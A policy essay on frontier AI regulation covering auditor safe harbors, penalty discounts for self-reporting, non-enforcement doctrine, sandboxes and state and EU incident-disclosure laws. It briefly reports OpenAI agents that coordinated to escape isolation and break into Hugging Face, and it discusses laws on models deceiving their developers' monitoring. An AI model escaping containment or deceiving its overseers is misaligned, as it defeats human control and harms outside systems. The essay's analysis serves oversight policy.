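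Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would give relief to the independent auditors who check developers. They argue that publishing documents can't create justified trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Companies would publish summaries or redacted reports and, in some cases, share full reports with regulators.

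Auditors and outside researchers may avoid safety research and auditing if it exposes them to legal risk, so Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for such work done in good faith. The protection would depend on auditors following established best practice, and it must not open a liability gap, which presumably means that injured people should still have someone to hold responsible. Illinois's SB 3444 would leave such a gap for the largest harms. Gabriel Weil, who criticised the bill for asking too little of developers, is a co-author of the paper, though co-authors did not have to endorse every recommendation.

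A regulator that offers relief could ask for a safety case in return. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The developer argues from evidence that its system poses no unacceptable risk in a particular use. It has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe and persuade a reviewer otherwise. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases. Asking for one partly answers the complaint that officials don't know which questions to ask, since the developer has to identify the risks and explain why its evidence is enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false assurance because they are very hard to write well and to review. They also say that regulators would have to build up the capacity to review them.

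### How large the discount should be

None of these proposals specifies how lightly a regulator should treat a company that reports itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) derived an answer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an authority examines each company with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* if it finds that the company has broken a rule. Breaking the rule and keeping quiet therefore costs a company *p* × *s* on average. A company that cares only about averages will break the rule if it gains at least that much.

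Now suppose the authority charges a smaller penalty, *r*, to any company that reports itself, and takes no further action against it. A company that has broken the rule will report if *r* is no larger than *p* × *s*, so breaking the rule costs the smaller of the two amounts. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, this cost does not change, so the same companies break the rule, but now they report it. In practice the authority would set *r* slightly lower, to give companies a definite reason to report.

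The authority also saves money because it no longer has to examine companies that report their own violations. It must keep examining the others at the same rate, or companies will have less to lose by staying silent and will stop reporting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the law requires developers to test whether a model can escape its test environment. The penalty for skipping the test is $40 million, and the regulator catches 25% of the developers that skip it, so a developer that skips it and stays silent pays $10 million on average. One developer would save $6 million by skipping the test and another would save $12 million. What they do depends on how much the regulator charges developers that report themselves.

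| Charge for a self-report | Developer that would save $6 million | Developer that would save $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Runs the test | Skips it and keeps quiet |
| $9.5 million | Runs the test | Skips it and reports |
| Nothing | Skips it and reports | Skips it and reports |

Cutting a $40 million penalty by a quarter would not lead developers to report violations, because they would still pay $30 million, three times the $10 million that staying silent costs on average. A reduced penalty of $9.5 million would lead them to report, and the only developers that would newly skip the test are those that would save between $9.5 million and $10 million by doing so. Full forgiveness would also lead developers to report, but it would remove the deterrent, because any developer could skip the test, report the violation and keep the savings.

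The right discount in this example is therefore about 75%. In general, it is the penalty multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to get people to report. They also argued that the discount should shrink as the authority gathers evidence. A developer should get a large reduction for confessing before anyone suspects it and a small one for confessing after investigators arrive.

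Their result also holds if the harm happens by chance and companies report the harm itself. They gave the example of a firm that takes precautions against pollution leaks and reports any leaks that happen anyway. A developer whose model escapes despite some precautions is in much the same position.

If the regulator catches only 1% of violations, however, a developer that stays silent pays an average of $0.4 million. The regulator then has to set the penalty for a reported violation below that, a discount of more than 99%. This does not weaken deterrence much, because there was hardly any to begin with. Both developers would skip the test with or without the offer.

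But reporting usually has costs that the regulator doesn't control. Suppose publicity would cost a developer $1 million in lost business. With a 25% chance of detection, the regulator can lower its charge to $8.5 million and reporting is still cheaper for the developer. With a 1% chance, even complete forgiveness isn't enough, because it saves the developer only $0.4 million on average. Forgiveness falls further short if customers or victims can sue over what the report reveals.

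It could raise the penalty instead, but it would need a penalty of $1 billion to bring the average cost of silence back to $10 million. Detection depends on inspectors' skill as well as the number of inspections. If inspectors at the 25% regulator failed to recognise half of the violations they saw, the average cost of silence would fall to $5 million, and the most the regulator could charge for a report would also halve. Kaplow and Shavell found that such errors make self-reporting more valuable, because an authority has to examine more companies to achieve the same deterrence and each report saves it more work. The regulators that would gain the most from reports may therefore be the least able to attract them.

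The savings also shrink when detection is rare, because an authority that examines few companies saves little by examining fewer, and it still has to process every report. The case for the trade then rests mostly on the value of early warning. Kaplow and Shavell mention this only in a footnote, where they say that early warning of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. When a model has copied itself somewhere or broken into a system, early warning could be the main reason to want the report.

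### When nobody knows the odds

Kaplow and Shavell assumed that companies know their chances of detection and whether they have broken a rule. Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI. No one has a good estimate of how likely a regulator is to discover that a model in internal use acted outside its limits. It is also not always clear that such an incident breaks any law. LawAI doubted that state reporting laws covered OpenAI's July breach, and the Justice Department does not treat a system's unexpected behaviour as a crime in itself. If an incident carries no penalty, a regulator cannot offer to reduce it in exchange for disclosure.

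Kaplow and Shavell accepted that some people underestimate the odds of being caught, that a firm may not know that the law restricts one of its chemicals, and that some people know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The last point is the most damaging for AI. A regulator might catch 25% of violations overall and set the fine for a self-reported violation at $9.5 million, but a developer whose incident left no trace outside the company knows that its own risk is closer to 1%, so it will keep quiet. The reports will come from developers whose incidents were likely to come out anyway, and the regulator will learn least about the incidents it is least able to detect.

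Defenders of the trade can reply that the regulator can make a workable offer without knowing the exact odds of detection. The penalty for a disclosed incident only has to be lower than the one the company expects, on average, if it stays silent, and a company that dislikes uncertainty will accept a somewhat higher penalty to avoid it. The regulator can also offer a larger discount for incidents that are hard to detect, such as those inside a developer's own test environment. If it misjudges the discount, it will lose some deterrence or miss some reports, but it may still learn more than it would have without the offer.

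When there is no violation to report, legislators can make concealment the violation by listing events that a developer must report whether or not it did anything wrong. The developer then has to decide only whether a listed event happened. Kaplow and Shavell's examples include laws of this kind, such as one that punishes companies for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Kolt and colleagues' combination of a safe harbor for reporting and sanctions for misreporting works similarly. This is a substantial concession, because the regulator is then offering relief on top of a disclosure mandate and still has to catch developers that conceal events.

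Employees could make exposure more likely. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a company's employees do not always share its interest in silence, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear facilities to punish workers who report violations to it. If similar protection for AI researchers raised the chance of exposure from 1% to 10%, the expected cost of silence in the invented example would rise from $0.4 million to $4 million. A developer facing $1 million in bad publicity would then be better off reporting, even if the regulator charged it $2.5 million.

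## The case against the trade

The calculations behind penalty discounts for self-reporting assume that officials set the discount in the public interest and offer every company the same terms. Critics doubt that officials will do this, or that anyone else could tell if they didn't.

Much of the critics' evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced its sandbox for financial technology firms in 2015, and more than 50 countries followed. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, reviewed that decade and found evidence that sandboxes help the firms inside them, but almost none about whether they help anyone else. Allen thought it "foolhardy" to rush into AI sandboxes that roll back legal protections. The EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes, but whether they can deliver both innovation and safety is "an open and contested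 question", according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has made a similar case about frontier developers. Its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would give developers no immunity or safe harbor in return for complying.

### Who can check a decision not to enforce

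People who might be harmed by an agency's decision not to penalize a company usually can't challenge that decision in court, though the company could challenge a penalty. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

Prisoners on death row in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA to put warnings on the labels of drugs used for executions, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for executions, that untrained staff would probably administer them, and that this use broke federal drug law. The FDA's commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, and said that even if it did, it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The prisoners then sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge most agency decisions,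 including failures to act.

That act makes an exception for decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". All nine justices sided with the FDA, and eight of them held that courts should presume a refusal to enforce falls within the exception. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion gave several reasons. An agency is better able than a court to judge whether it would win and whether its staff would do more good working on another violation. An agency that does nothing generally isn't coercing anyone, and it leaves judges no action to examine. Prosecutors, too, have long decided for themselves whom to charge.

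The presumption gives way if Congress has told the agency when to act. Rehnquist's example was a law on union elections, under which the Labor Secretary "shall" investigate a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. In a footnote he left open whether the presumption also gives way when an agency refuses to act solely because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction, or when its general policy of non-enforcement is so extreme that it abdicates its duties. Justice William Brennan, who joined the opinion, thought courts could also step in if a refusal violated constitutional rights or if an official refused to act in return for a bribe.

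Challengers have struggled to use these exceptions. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to take enforcement action that petitioners wanted. The court of appeals found no standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's regulations for reviewing the decision, and rejected the claim that the commission had abdicated its responsibilities.

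The FDA had asked for nothing in return for its inaction, so the justices did not have to consider a bargain. A signed letter with conditions gives a court more to examine than silence does, and in that respect Rehnquist's reasoning applies poorly to it. But a challenger would probably still have to find a statute that limited the agency's choice. Brennan's example of a bribe looks closer to a trade, though a developer that discloses safety data gives it to the public's representatives and enriches no one.

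Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption far too broad, since it would protect a refusal even if the agency's reasons were a sham. He would have let courts review refusals and defer to honest choices about resources. He argued that the tradition of leaving prosecutors alone, if it applied at all, should cover only decisions not to punish past conduct, not refusals to act on a health or safety problem. Under Marshall's rule, an agency could easily forgive a developer that reported a break-in by its model, but would have to justify a promise to overlook a risky system still in use. Courts did not adopt this distinction, but legislators could write it into a law authorising such bargains.

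Supporters of the trade can reply that regulators would never have enforced every rule anyway. Rehnquist noted that an agency generally can't act against every technical violation. An understaffed agency ignores most violations without telling anyone or getting anything in return, and outsiders can criticise a published letter far more easily than a case that was never opened. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) scrapped its no-action programme partly because it lacked enough transparency and outside participation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Policies* (2022). When the Bureau revived the letters in January 2025, it required public posting and 60 days for comment, as Mayer Brown's *New Action On No-Action Letters* (2025) explains. Publicity lets other officials object even where courts won't,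 as Utah's Medical Licensing Board did over one of that state's AI agreements.

This reply is good but incomplete. A company that an agency has neglected still has to worry that the agency will turn to it next year, and a letter removes that worry. The company therefore gains more from a letter than from neglect, and the disclosure has to be worth the difference. Negotiating letters also takes staff time away from investigations. Allen cites a 2019 report in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated what their sandboxes would need.

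ARI would deal with the problem in the statute. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for Congress to direct named agencies to penalise developers that fail to evaluate and address frontier risks, so that the consequences do not depend on "political whims". The group objects to officials' discretion both to relax and to restrict. It complains that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back a release, without published rules. A statutory duty to penalise would resemble the union-election law, so it might give courts a standard for reviewing inaction, but it would also leave the agency with little to offer developers in return for disclosure.

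Even narrow, temporary relief is open to this objection. Statutory immunity is better in one respect, because a judge would decide whether the developer had met the conditions. But it can also stop other people from suing, a check that remains when an agency refuses to act, as Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*.

### Unequal treatment

A company with a no-action letter can do something that its rivals might face charges for. Allen calls this "picking winners" and notes that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing among applicants to a sandbox. Being chosen seems valuable, since economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found evidence that Britain's sandbox helped young firms raise capital. Allen worries that innovation may become harder for the firms that regulators turned away, though the study doesn't settle whether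 that happened.

Companies with good lawyers and connections are better placed to ask for forbearance. An application to the SEC must cite the exact subsection of the statute, and a start-up may not have anyone who can draft one. Under its 2025 policy, the CFPB refused to consider applications from its own former attorneys acting as outside counsel, "to avoid ethical conflicts", the trade publication Banking Dive reported. Connections may matter even more when the decision is made near the top of government. The National Taxpayers Union's *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* supports sandboxes in principle but criticises the SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, for centralising regulatory authority in the White House and allowing overly broad and lengthy waivers.

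Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues more bluntly in its fact sheet *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026) that a sandbox gives the largest technology companies a convenient way to evade consumer protection, anti-discrimination and anti-fraud laws. Whether a sandbox allows this depends heavily on its terms. Utah's agreements suspend named rules for a limited time and would not protect a company that broke any other rule.

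Regulators can reduce the unfairness by opening relief to everyone in the same position. SEC staff sometimes let other companies rely on a no-action letter, but the CFPB's 2017 letter to Upstart covered Upstart alone, as Manatt's *New From the CFPB* noted. In its *No-Action Letter Policy Statement* (2025), the CFPB instead promised to invite an applicant's competitors to apply on the same topic, and never to approve a letter for only one firm.

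The law firm Clark Hill's *CFPB Reboots No-Action Letter and Sandbox Policies* objected that inviting competitors would reveal an applicant's business strategy to them, and called the rule about former attorneys needlessly restrictive and possibly unconstitutional. Inviting competitors would be practical in frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers, but a request for relief might show the others what the applicant was about to build. Although the invitations make the relief fairer, they also give developers a reason to disclose less or not to apply.

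The objection applies less to self-reports, because no competitor could report the same incident and an agency can publish one discount for everybody who reports in time. It therefore applies mainly to letters and sandboxes. Blanket immunity largely avoids the problem too, since any developer that meets the conditions qualifies, but the conditions can favour the biggest companies. SB 3444 in Illinois, which Anthropic opposed, would protect only developers above its computing thresholds.

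### Dependence on the companies

Allen also worries about regulatory capture, in which officials put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption, because an agency that hears about a technology mostly from the companies selling it, and seldom from independent researchers or consumer groups, may come to see things as the companies do. Allen calls this "cognitive capture" and thinks it is more likely when the technology is complicated and the agency has few experts of its own to question what it hears.

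Bargaining gives officials a further reason to lean towards the company. They have selected it, spent staff time on it and told the public that it deserves special treatment, so its failure would embarrass them. Allen, borrowing a term from the law professor Deirdre Ahern, warns that the regulator can become a "cheerleader". Such a regulator may also be reluctant to share what it learns with other agencies running their own trials, because it wants its own firms to succeed.

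Some evidence for this comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied securities regulators' sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. The regulators kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee platforms long after they had nominally left the sandbox. They also tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had hurt consumers badly enough to draw public attention. Sarro's study does not isolate the effect of the relationship, since regulators with no sandbox might have been just as slow to recognise new risks.

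In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised a related concern about a federal AI law that OpenAI had proposed that month. The law would have CAISI, the federal testing center, develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepted that some industry input is unavoidable, because most of the expertise sits inside the labs, but wanted the center to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. Otherwise, Khan argued, the center would lend the government's credibility to what the industry preferred. The center would also have to hire people who had worked at the labs, and Khan found no conflict-of-interest rules or cooling-off periods in OpenAI's plan.

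These problems come with any close supervision, including the kind that critics of the trade favour. ARI wants a dedicated federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Its examiners would depend on the developers for access and explanations, just as sandbox officials do. ARI plans to rotate the teams and restrict movement between examiners and developers, but an agency that grants relief could do the same.

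Forbearance also gives officials a stake in having been right about the company. Expiry dates help by making the agency review its decision. DTC's letter and Upstart's first one both ran for three years, though the officials reviewing them might be the ones who had signed them. The CFPB's record also shows that officials can turn against a programme. It expanded the letters in 2019 and rescinded the policy in 2022, and its leaders later described the programmes as "special legal immunities and favors", according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals*. A captured agency would be unlikely to do that, but by then the Bureau had new leadership. An agency can drop its safeguards just as easily. In May 2025 a later acting director withdrew 67 of the Bureau's guidance documents in a single notice, according to Morgan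 Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025).

An agency that relies on voluntary self-reports also has a reason not to upset the companies that send them. In the Southwest Airlines case, an aviation official let the airline keep flying planes it had reported as overdue for inspection. This objection barely applies to blanket immunity, which involves no continuing relationship with an agency.

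Allen also doubts that regulators need to relax rules to learn. Many financial agencies run "innovation hubs", which give companies guidance and let officials ask informally about new products. These hubs are a serious alternative when a company wants advice about its plans, but a less convincing one when it would rather hide a failure, since guidance gives it no reason to admit it.

### Relief that looks like approval

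In December 2020 the CFPB issued an order giving Payactiv, a company that lets employees draw their wages before payday, a temporary safe harbor from liability under a federal lending law. In June 2022 it told Payactiv that it might end the order because the company had wrongly suggested in public statements that the CFPB endorsed its products. Less than three weeks later Payactiv asked the CFPB to end the order, saying that it wanted to move quickly on fee changes the order did not cover. Upstart had left its own program for much the same reason.

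Payactiv was not alone. When the Bureau closed its programmes that year, it complained that some firms had publicly claimed benefits that it "expressly did not" confer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Scraps No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Programs* (2022). A disclaimer in the letter isn't enough to prevent this. The Upstart letter stated that it did not endorse any particular variables or modelling techniques.

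A ban on advertising no-action letters does more, and the CFPB's 2025 policy included one. Securities law, as reproduced by FindLaw, goes further. It says that no action or inaction by the SEC counts as approval of a security, and it makes telling investors otherwise unlawful. Legislators could easily write a similar rule for AI developers.

Such a ban can't stop people from inferring that the regulator approves of the company. The Bank for International Settlements economists could not rule out that investors had treated admission to Britain's sandbox as a "stamp of approval". Publishing letters makes relief easier to check, but it also tells more people that a company has one. In AI, this could do real harm if hospitals or utilities took a letter about one rule as evidence that a model was safe.

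This objection applies to both kinds of relief, but it is stronger against immunity and anything else that changes what a court will decide. That may be why ARI also rejects a weaker protection, a presumption that a developer is not liable if it complied with federal rules. A court would then have to start from the view that the developer had behaved properly, whereas a misleading advertisement only gives customers that impression.

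### Liability as a backstop

The AI groups' central argument is about immunity. OpenAI asked for liability protections in 2025 and backed SB 3444, but its June 2026 proposal opposed "blanket safe harbors". Khan called this "a stance rather than a standard". Under the proposal, the testing center could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and a developer could release the model without penalty if the center missed its deadline. A developer that disagreed with the testers would face little more than bad publicity before release, leaving liability for severe harm as the main consequence.

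Khan therefore argues that audits and disclosure can show that a developer failed to meet its obligations, but don't bind anyone unless the failure has consequences. A law would have to specify how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the federal rules protects the developer or merely counts as evidence that it took care. Khan concedes that liability has limits too, since a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

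This is a strong argument against the RISE Act and SB 3444, which would give up some of the consequences in exchange for published documents. It is much weaker against a no-action letter or a reduced penalty, because injured people keep whatever claims they had. ARI draws a similar line for the private organisations that might one day verify developers' safety practices. It would allow them limited protection from liability while government examiners do the same work, and reduce that protection as the public comes to depend on the private checks.

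ARI's blueprint also makes one concession to developers. The government would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrected errors in its filings in good faith. The word "alone" suggests that the government could still penalise the conduct disclosed. In the earlier invented example, a developer that skipped the escape test and admitted it would still face the full $40 million penalty, compared with an average of $10 million if it stayed silent. Protection this narrow would not persuade it to come forward. ARI would instead require quarterly filings about the automation of AI research, punish knowingly false statements in them, and separately require developers to report safety incidents promptly.

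## The case for requiring disclosure instead

Supporters of a disclosure mandate argue that the government shouldn't have to give up enforcement to get information it can demand. Only developers that want relief will make that trade, and each decides what to offer. A mandate also covers reluctant developers and doesn't let officials grant favours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first state law on frontier developers, states in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

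The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The immunity bill, SB 3444, has a similar title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. The EU has also begun to enforce its own rules, and the FTC has used its general investigative powers.

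| Source of the duty | What the developer must report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Public safety framework and model reports; critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, three months for summaries | $1 million per violation | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
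| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents, three months for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same, plus an annual independent audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours for incidents, three months for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same, plus the unredacted audit report |
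| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, answers to requests, model access, serious incidents | AI Office | Two to 15 days for incidents, under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
| FTC demand | Whatever documents or testimony the demand covers | FTC | By the date in the demand | None directly, but a court can order compliance | Material that the company hands over in the investigation |

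### What the state laws require

The three state laws share nearly identical definitions, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted. The laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer writes the framework itself but must then follow it, which makes its commitments legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation group METR for developers' staff. With each new model, the developer must also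 publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

The summaries about internal use go to the state in confidence. They matter because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explained. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

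All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage;
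- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Smaller developers must also report, but these laws impose civil penalties for failing to report only on large developers.

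Illinois is the only state to require an outside audit. Large developers will have to hire an auditor each year, and they may not have a financial interest in the auditor or make its fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may forbid it to take notes or make copies, and the state will receive only a redacted report. The audit will test whether the developer complied with the law's disclosure rules, including its duty to follow its own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company with a weak framework. The requirement is delayed until 2028, which MultiState expects will give auditors time to develop the expertise.

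### Compulsion by the EU and the FTC

The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 24, the Office sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thought they were less simple than the title suggests.

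Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must also report serious incidents, and Kodama and Chen list the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. An initial report to an American state will contain much less: the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and the reason it qualifies.

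These deadlines did not prevent complaints about OpenAI's break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported. OpenAI may have sent the Office a confidential report that Benifei did not know about. If it did not, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI in July for failing to report.

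The FTC has no AI reporting law to enforce, but it can demand evidence when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency's October demands to Anthropic and OpenAI cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi also reports that on October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Through demands like these, the FTC can obtain internal emails and sworn answers, far more than a state will learn from a quarterly summary.

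But an agency can't investigate a problem it doesn't know about. Both companies had already publicly disclosed their July incidents when the FTC wrote its demands, so its staff knew roughly which documents to ask for. The agency's authority also depends on harm to consumers, so it may not cover a dangerous capability in a model that no customer has used. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that prospect may make other developers more reluctant to disclose.

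In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, also announced an industry-wide mandate to give immediate notice of incidents and remedy them, Curi reported. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring the mandate.

### What a mandate misses

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether agencies could run the disclosure rules proposed for AI. An agency has to know what to ask for, which they consider difficult without expertise in AI or a view of the company's systems. Disclosure still appears to require little work from an agency, because the company collects the information and the agency can demand everything "relevant" without understanding how developers build a model.

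The July break-ins show how easily a definition can miss an important event. They injured no one, and any property damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the fourth type of critical safety incident could plausibly apply. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not have excused it from reporting. But OpenAI would still have been the first to judge whether the agents had used deception against it and whether this materially raised a catastrophic risk.

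People who have to classify their own activities often read the categories narrowly. Guha and colleagues report that after a 2020 executive order required US agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its face scanning because it refused to classify the technology as AI. A developer whose reports could attract investigators has a stronger motive to read the rules narrowly. New York's law partly remedies this by letting the state's new office add reporting requirements by regulation as it learns what it has missed.

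A developer can also comply while disclosing little. It writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking any promise there, so it has a reason to promise little. New York requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and a false statement is not a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas in the EU a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

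An agency also cannot assume that the information it receives is accurate. Guha and colleagues say that catching misstatements takes auditors or whistleblowers, and cite American food labels as an example. Regulators stopped testing random samples of food, and a government watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a violation, and their reports may uncover more than the filings do. New York's law has no such provision.

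Disclosure works better in the securities market, and Guha and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, analysts translate filings into prices, and investors can easily buy something else. The state AI laws have few of these supports. They create no right for anyone to sue over a violation, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing or misleading report. The incident reports are confidential, so analysts will not read them.

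Much depends on the officials who receive the reports. In California and Illinois the reports go to emergency agencies, and in New York they go to a financial regulator. Few of the staff are likely to have trained or tested a frontier model, though New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, and that money could pay for specialists. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

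The states will also find it hard to pool what they learn. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the federal government or to "appropriate" state agencies, which probably means their own, and neither law provides for sharing the internal-use summaries. New York's law is broader and lets its office send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities". Narayan proposed that New York use this freedom to share reports with other states, without new legislation, through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The proposal is practical, but the confidentiality clause in New York's law refers only to New York's public-records law. Another state's records law would govern a copy held there, and developers might write their summaries more cautiously if they expected other states to receive them.

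### A compulsory minimum with relief above it

A legislature could combine mandatory disclosure with leniency for voluntary disclosure. It would list what every developer must report, punish concealing a listed item more heavily than the underlying failure, and offer leniency only for information beyond the list. A developer would get nothing for reporting a listed incident on time, but it could earn a lighter penalty by admitting what it did wrong before the incident or by reporting a near miss that was not on the list. This is stricter than Kolt and colleagues' plan, whose safe harbor seems to protect compulsory reports too.

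An invented example shows why the design needs both the heavier penalty and the relief. Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitoring system, and the law requires the developer to report the incident. The developer also knows that it skipped a test it had promised in its framework, a separate violation with a $1 million penalty. It can stay silent, file a bare report that does not mention the test, or disclose everything. Either report costs $0.3 million in staff time and lost goodwill. If the developer stays silent, the state has a 25% chance of discovering both violations. If it files the bare report, investigators have a 50% chance of discovering the skipped test. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

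| Penalty for hiding the incident | Penalty for the skipped test, if admitted | Silence | Bare report | Full disclosure | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | Silence |
| $1 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | Silence |
| $10 million | $1 million | $2.75 million | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | Bare report |
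| $10 million | $0.4 million | $2.75 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | Full disclosure |

The top row resembles the state laws with their maximum penalties for a first violation. Relief alone doesn't change the developer's decision, because silence is still cheaper. A heavier penalty for concealment alone gets the developer to file a report, but the report leaves out the skipped test. Combining the two gets the developer to explain what went wrong. The state could also get full disclosure by forgiving the skipped test entirely and leaving the concealment penalty at $1 million, but developers could then skip the test at little cost.

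The design still needs a reasonable chance of detection. If the state discovered only 2% of hidden incidents, the concealment penalty would have to rise to about $35 million to have the same effect. None of the state laws allows a penalty close to that, while the EU's limit is high enough for a company with a turnover of a little over €1 billion.

To trade forbearance for disclosure, California and New York would need to change more than the size of their fines. In both states, one agency receives the incident reports and only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so the officials who learn of a failure cannot promise leniency. In Illinois, the attorney general also receives the reports, and in the EU, the Commission both collects information and imposes fines.

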